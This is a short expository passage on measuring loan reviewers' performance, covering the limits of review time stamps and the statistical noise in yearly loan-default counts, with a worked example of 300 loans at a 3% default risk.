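Time stamps help to find such cases, since nobody can read a 30-page file in four seconds. Less extreme times are a poor guide, because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch or know exactly which page to check. Faster work can also be more accurate, as it was for the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study with the 50% threshold.

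Later defaults are an imperfect measure of a reviewer's judgment, though they seem the most objective. They cover only approved loans, so a reviewer can keep them low by rejecting every doubtful applicant. They are also few, so the yearly count depends heavily on chance. If a reviewer approves 300 loans a year, each with a 3% risk of default, the expected number of defaults is nine, but the actual number will usually fall anywhere from 3 to 15 by chance alone.
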